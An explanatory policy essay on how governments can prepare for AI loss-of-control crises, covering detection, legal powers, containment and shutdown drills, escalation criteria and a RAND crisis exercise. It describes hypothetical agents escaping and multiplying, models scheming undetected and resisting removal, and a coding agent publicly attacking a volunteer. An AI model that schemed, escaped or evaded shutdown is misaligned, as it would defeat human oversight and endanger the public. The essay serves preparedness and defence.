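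Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. If each of the 12 had an independent 90% chance of working, all of them would work only 28% of the time (0.9¹²). At 99% each, all of them would work 89% of the time. This calculation probably overstates the problem, since the raters could answer only yes or no, and slow or partial containment still limits the damage. But it is a good reason to test the capabilities together as well as individually.

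The pilot also found that governments would be less able to improvise in a crisis involving loss of control or concentration of power than in a biological or cyber attack. In 62% of the ratings for loss of control and 57% of those for concentration of power, the scenario called for a capability that officials could not improvise, compared with 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyber attacks. This is plausible, because health and cybersecurity agencies have handled outbreaks and intrusions before, while no agency has ever removed an AI system that resisted removal.

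The method identifies what governments need, but it doesn't show what any particular government already has. Britain checks this through its National Capabilities Assessment, which covered 23 response capabilities in 2026. No department is responsible for working out which of those capabilities an AI crisis would require.

### What a loss-of-control plan contains

A plan for responding to loss of control has to save time above all. Suppose that AI agents have escaped from a company and the number of copies doubles every six hours. The hours in the table are invented.

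| Step | Without a plan | With a plan |
|---|---|---|
| The company confirms the escape and tells the government | 12 hours | 6 hours |
| Officials agree who is in charge | 12 hours | None |
| Lawyers find a suitable power and draft an order | 18 hours | 3 hours |
| Cloud companies find and cut off the machines | 18 hours | 9 hours |
| **Total** | **60 hours** | **18 hours** |
| **Growth in copies** | **About 1,000-fold** | **8-fold** |

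Real agents would probably run short of money or computers before they multiplied a thousandfold, but the difference between the columns would still be very large. Most of the savings in time come from decisions that officials can make years in advance at almost no cost.

**Detection** comes first, and governments depend heavily on companies for it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, reports that current methods rely on tests before release and on monitoring by developers, with little outside checking. Problems are even harder to detect in models that anyone can download, because nobody may be monitoring them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven warning signs, including deception, manipulation and scheming,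 which means covertly pursuing the wrong goals while appearing to behave well. These are the right things to worry about, but a model that schemes successfully won't appear to be scheming. Officials should therefore also arrange to hear about signs that are harder to hide, such as unexplained cloud bills, unfamiliar accounts and gaps in a company's records.

**A lead agency** prevents arguments over who is in charge. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the think tank Chatham House, proposes giving national AI safety and security institutes a formal part in crisis response. The proposal is based partly on the response to WannaCry, malicious software that infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was new, but it could coordinate the response because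 people trusted its technical knowledge. Even so, some hospital trusts shut down their own systems as a precaution because central advice had not reached them soon enough.

An AI institute would have the technical knowledge but little experience of managing emergencies. It may work better for the usual national crisis centre to take command, with the institute's staff in the room to decide an agreed list of questions.

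**Legal powers** should let the government demand data from companies, temporarily restrict a system's operation and ask other states for help. Wilkinson and colleagues want these powers to take effect automatically under predefined conditions, subject to scrutiny by the courts and the public. Britain's general emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, lets ministers make regulations that lapse after 30 days. Ministers have treated it as a last resort and did not use it even for COVID-19. A plan that relies on it should include draft regulations, the names of the companies they would bind and the evidence a minister would need before signing.

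**Containment** can start at several points. The developer can stop serving the model, cloud companies can close the accounts it uses, and network operators can block its traffic. Wilkinson and colleagues distinguish a kill switch, which shuts down or pauses a system, from a circuit breaker, which interrupts a model when it starts producing particular dangerous outputs. Somani and colleagues warn that firewalls and malware detection may not be enough, and that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. This is another reason to work on early detection, since every later step becomes harder as the agents spread.

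**Contact with other states** matters because the servers involved in a crisis may be abroad. A British minister cannot order the operator of a data centre in Virginia to switch off a server, so a British plan needs to name an American official who can. Governments can also draft agreements before countries are ready to sign them. The United States led the drafting of an amendment to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, years before countries adopted it at Kigali in 2016.

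Wilkinson and colleagues argue that a crisis may be the only realistic route to binding global rules on AI. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments created the Financial Stability Board and agreed stricter rules for banks. It helped that all the major economies had suffered at once, experts understood how the trouble had spread, and finance ministries and central banks already existed. COVID-19 did far more damage but led to much weaker cooperation, because governments disputed its origin and blamed one another. An AI crisis could easily resemble the pandemic, with two rivals each suspecting the other of an attack. Three historical cases are too few to predict what would happen, so it is worth having a draft treaty ready, but governments should not rely on a crisis to get it signed.

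### Deciding when an incident is an emergency

Emergency plans take effect only once somebody declares an emergency, and Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for doing so in a loss-of-control incident. Officials will often have to decide before they know whether an alarm is real. Suppose that switching off a popular model for a day would cost €2 billion, while letting runaway agents operate for another day would cost €50 billion. If the shutdown would prevent the whole loss, it is worthwhile whenever the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 4% (2 ÷ 50). At that threshold, there could be 24 false alarms for every real one. Few ministers would keep their jobs after a second false alarm, so there is a strong case for agreeing the criteria publicly beforehand and making shutdowns less disruptive.

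Gomez, Harré and colleagues drew up criteria for deciding when an incident calls for an international response (*Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, 2026). An assessor checks whether AI was a cause, how severe the harm is, whether it crosses borders and whether it is reversible. Three kinds of event qualify for an international response immediately, even if nobody has been hurt: help with weapons of mass destruction, the escape or theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control over a model. This follows the precedent of smallpox, which countries must report to the World Health Organization from the first case. The criteria also cover near misses and let assessors combine small incidents that share a cause.

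The researchers then applied the criteria to ten incidents. Five warranted an international response, two an alert and three neither. The criteria worked well for sudden events with a clear cause, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Claude, but less well for harm made up of many small pieces. For example, the chatbot Grok produced up to about 6,700 sexualised images of people an hour without their consent. A single image would not have counted as severe, so the incident qualified only because the assessors could group the images.

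The hardest incident for a loss-of-control planner to classify involved a coding agent that publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its work. Nobody could identify the agent's operator or the model behind it. The assessors put the incident in the alert category, although losing control of a system is on the list of events that count immediately. This may well have been sensible, since the harm was small, but it shows that explicit criteria still leave a lot to judgement. The July attack on Hugging Face would be another useful test, because a developer seems to have lost control of its system but little damage was done.

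Ten incidents are a small sample, and the team that wrote the criteria also scored the incidents. A government could cheaply run a better test by giving the same incidents to several groups of officials and comparing their answers. If one group declares an emergency and another takes no action, the criteria need more work.

### What a crisis exercise found

The best public evidence on how officials would react comes from a RAND exercise described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). RAND ran the same two-hour scenario four times, starting in spring 2025, with participants playing senior members of the US National Security Council. In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that AI agents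 had acted on their own, had spread around the world and were taking over factories. The agents did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

Players' decisions depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, for instance around Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If the agents were acting alone, they wanted China's help immediately to lock down networks. It would be very hard to mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation in the same week, and wrongly blaming China for an accident could lead to war.

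Players therefore wanted a way to trace an attack quickly. METR's six-day reconstruction of the Hugging Face attack suggests this is possible when the developer is known and opens its records. An attack by agents of unknown origin would take longer to trace, and a government might have to act before it knew who was responsible. Some steps make sense whoever is responsible, such as isolating data centres that may be compromised and protecting military communications.

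The players also found that they lacked much of the information and infrastructure they wanted. They did not know which machines were most at risk, whether anyone could shut down only those machines, or what a shutdown would do to the economy. They asked for backup systems for finance, food and health care, for communications that the agents could not have compromised, and for a private channel to China. The hotline that Washington took steps to set up in September 2026 would partly meet the request for a private channel. Some players wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

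The exercise is good evidence of the questions people would ask, but it can't show which answers would work. Players had no time to prepare, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled 33 of the 50 places. The scenario also assumed that agents had already spread everywhere, so it can't be used to estimate how likely that spread is. RAND plans to give players in later runs some of the capabilities they asked for, which would better test whether those capabilities help.

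### Resilience and the case of cryptography

Emergency plans deal with what officials do once a crisis has begun. Resilience is a society's ability to resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it and adapt. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) examines how to reduce the harm from a dangerous AI capability that may spread whatever governments do. A society can avoid a harmful use of AI, defend against it or remedy the damage.

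For cyberattacks on hospitals, avoidance might mean keeping some machines off the internet so that there are fewer to attack, defence might mean repairing software flaws, and a remedy might mean restoring patient records from backups. If criminals make 100 attempts a year, 20% succeed and each success costs €10 million, the expected annual loss is €200 million. Halving the number of attempts, the success rate and the cost of each success would reduce it to €25 million. Three modest improvements can therefore reduce the loss as much as cutting one of these factors by 87.5%, provided that the same failure doesn't defeat all three.

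Cryptography is a recent example of successful preparation. It protects payments, messages and software updates with mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly with ordinary computers. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could solve the problems behind the most common methods. Nobody knew when such a machine would exist, but the US standards agency, NIST, invited proposals for replacement methods in 2016 and published the first three standards in August 2024.

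In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026), the companies announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses do not affect the new standards. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026), Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use, but saw no immediate threat.

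The replacement was ready because people had prepared for a different danger. The standards took NIST eight years. If it had started on the day of the announcement and worked at the same pace, it would have finished in late 2034. Better cryptography was worth having for several reasons, so nobody in 2016 had to estimate the probability that AI would break a cipher.

But a published standard protects only the systems that use it. Three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish switching in the first half of 2027, and a small hospital with old equipment may need much longer. However quickly everyone switches, a spy agency that copied encrypted messages years ago can read them if it learns to break the old method.

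There was also some luck. On 30 November, Anthropic had published a new attack, found by an internal model, on certain problems in lattice mathematics, the basis of two of the new standards. The attack needs a quantum computer. A panel of cryptographers concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that it breaks neither standard, but expects the attack to improve. NIST remains confident in its standards. It had also hedged, since its third standard and a backup method selected in 2025 do not depend on lattices. Collingridge recommended this kind of flexibility, and it would have mattered a great deal if the attack had been a little stronger.

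Conditions for responding to other AI risks will seldom be this favourable. In this case, experts had known for 30 years what might fail and broadly how to replace it. The companies that made the discovery also chose to warn the government, which a criminal group would not have done. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes existing efforts to build resilience to AI as uneven and largely untested. Most are not yet ready to deploy.

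### What preparation cannot do

An emergency plan is little use against gradual disempowerment, because no single event would trigger it. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the researcher Benjamin Boudreaux warns that people may lose their ability to shape their own lives without "some clear, dramatic moment" when it happens. In the capability-planning pilot, none of the 13 capabilities was indispensable in a scenario about winning the race to advanced AI, and the researchers wondered whether that scenario was a problem for emergency response at all.

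Officials can still watch for gradual harm. Gomez and colleagues recommend the method financial firms use for fraud, which is to compare losses with a baseline and escalate when they exceed a set tolerance. In 2025 OpenAI reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Officials cannot declare an emergency every week over that figure, but they could declare one if it rose sharply.

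Officials will detect a slowly growing harm sooner if they compare each month with a fixed starting point rather than with the month before. If a harm grows by 2% a month, an alarm triggered by a 10% monthly rise will never sound, although the harm will double in three years. An alarm triggered by a 10% rise from a fixed starting point will sound after five months. However, companies hold nearly all the data, and they don't yet measure these harms in the same way. Even after a warning, a crisis centre can't supply the remedy, which will be ordinary political action such as changing tax or employment law.

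A response plan may also fail if people cannot regain control of an AI system. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) similarly calls a loss of control "bounded" if people can still contain it at great cost. Response plans are for these bounded cases. If regaining control is impossible, only measures taken beforehand can help, mainly by limiting what an AI system can reach.

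It is uncertain where the boundary lies. Michael Vermeer, also of RAND, examined technical ways to fight a rogue AI that had already spread around the world, including specialised AI programs that would hunt it down. He concluded that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably, and that these programs might themselves get out of control. A response that starts late therefore has poor prospects. A plan is still worth having, because officials in the first hours won't know which kind of incident they are facing, and acting fast may keep a bounded one from becoming worse.

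Preparation also has a political danger, because a minister who believes the country has a reliable off switch may allow riskier systems to run. That would be reasonable if the switch had worked in realistic tests, but reckless if it existed only in a document.

### Telling a working plan from a paper one

Governments need to test their crisis plans and fix the weaknesses they find. Britain's health department had a plan for responding to a cyberattack before WannaCry struck in 2017, but the National Audit Office later found that nobody had tested it at a local level and that hospitals did not know whom to call. Britain also rehearsed an influenza pandemic in 2016, in an exercise called Cygnus. The exercise exposed serious weaknesses, and officials had still not fixed many of them when COVID-19 arrived in 2020.

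An auditor can check a loss-of-control plan with a few practical tests.

| Part of the plan | What a paper plan offers | What an auditor should be able to see |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A promise that companies will report | A fake incident, planted with a company's consent, that reaches the government within hours |
| Lead agency | A diagram of committees | A named duty officer who answers an unannounced call at night |
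| Legal powers | A reference to emergency law | A drafted order that a judge or independent lawyer has reviewed |
| Containment | A statement that the model has an off switch | A timed shutdown of real servers, including copies held by cloud companies |
| Essential services | A requirement to have backups | A hospital that runs for a day without the AI system |
| Other states | A memorandum of cooperation | A joint drill in which each side has to contact the other |

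These tests cost money, and a shutdown drill can interrupt service to paying customers. A hospital should not risk patients' safety for the sake of a test. Companies and hospitals can begin by testing a small part of the system at a quiet hour, then extend the test as they gain confidence. A drill that goes perfectly may have been too easy, especially if everyone knew the date in advance.

The most informative record lists the faults that earlier drills exposed and the dates when each was fixed and retested. Because AI systems change quickly, a successful shutdown two years ago is weak evidence that today's models can be shut down. A government could require a new drill whenever a company deploys a much more capable model, and publish how long the shutdown took.
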